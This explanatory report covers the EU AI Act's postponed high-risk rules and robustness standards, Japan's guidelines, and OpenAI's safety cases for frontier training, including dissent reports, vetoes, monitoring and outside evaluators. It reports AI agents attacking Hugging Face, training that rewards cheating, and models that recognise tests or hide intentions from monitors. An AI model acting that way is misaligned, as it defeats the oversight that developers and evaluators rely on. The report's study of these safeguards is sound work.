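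The duty doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery. The school's program might not be covered at all, because the Act's list for education covers admissions, assessment and cheating in exams, and doesn't mention weapons.

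Providers who follow a harmonised European standard get a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume they comply unless there is evidence against it. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* lists robustness as the seventh item in the European Commission's request for such standards. The robustness standard will not be ready for some time. In December 2025, AESIA expected it to be prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness". Comments on that draft closed in Serbia on 6 January 2026, according to the national standards institute (ISS, 2025).

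Since then, robustness appears to have moved out of Part 2 (prEN 18229-2). The German standards institute's entry for the current draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), keeps the old title but has an abstract about transparency, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Part 2 as "Transparency". On 4 August 2026, work began on a separate Part 4 for accuracy, according to DIN, and on a Part 5 for robustness, for which DIN lists no draft. A company that plans its robustness tests around prEN 18229-2 should check whether it needs Part 5 instead.

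In Japan, the guidelines from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry are not legally binding. The ministries ask companies to match their precautions to the size and likelihood of the harm, and warn that companies may lose business if society finds their efforts insufficient. Japanese law still applies to any damage a system causes.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

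*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as a way for developers of the most advanced models to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. On 28 September 2026, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which applies the idea earlier by calling for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

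The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would fix training tasks that reward cheating, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and track whether models recognise when they are being tested. The guidelines cover only training, not internal or external deployment.

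According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague who did not help write the safety case would write a dissent report looking for flaws in its argument, and the training team would have to answer it. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto the training run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time.

The dissent report addresses an old weakness of safety cases. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

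The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the proposal as far better than current practice but doubts that even the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is that a company listing risks one by one will leave out those it hasn't imagined. He also wants more people to hold a veto, including board members and technical staff, and wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Counting attempts would also improve the statistics, since attempts are more common than successes and reveal a problem sooner.

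Three vetoes may also protect less than they seem to. Suppose each reviewer would approve one unsafe run in ten. If they judged independently, all three would approve one in 1,000. If each later reviewer approved 60% of the unsafe runs that the earlier ones had approved, all three would approve 3.6%, or about one in 28. The reviewers work for one company, read the same document and face the same release date, so their judgements may not be independent. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that months before the July attack, two employees warned executives about poor monitoring during tests and the executives ignored them. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

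By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process OpenAI had introduced, with a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and relies on several layers of protection in case one fails. The common-cause question also applies to these layers, because a model that recognised tests and left its intentions out of its written reasoning would weaken both the alignment tests and the monitoring.

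Outside assessors could test for that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on 16 November. One, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. A safety case needs claims like these, and someone other than its author will check them. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. Thezvi objects that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

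Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since proposed that all companies prove their safeguards adequate before their models exceed set limits on capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but the perplexity values it has published come from internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.
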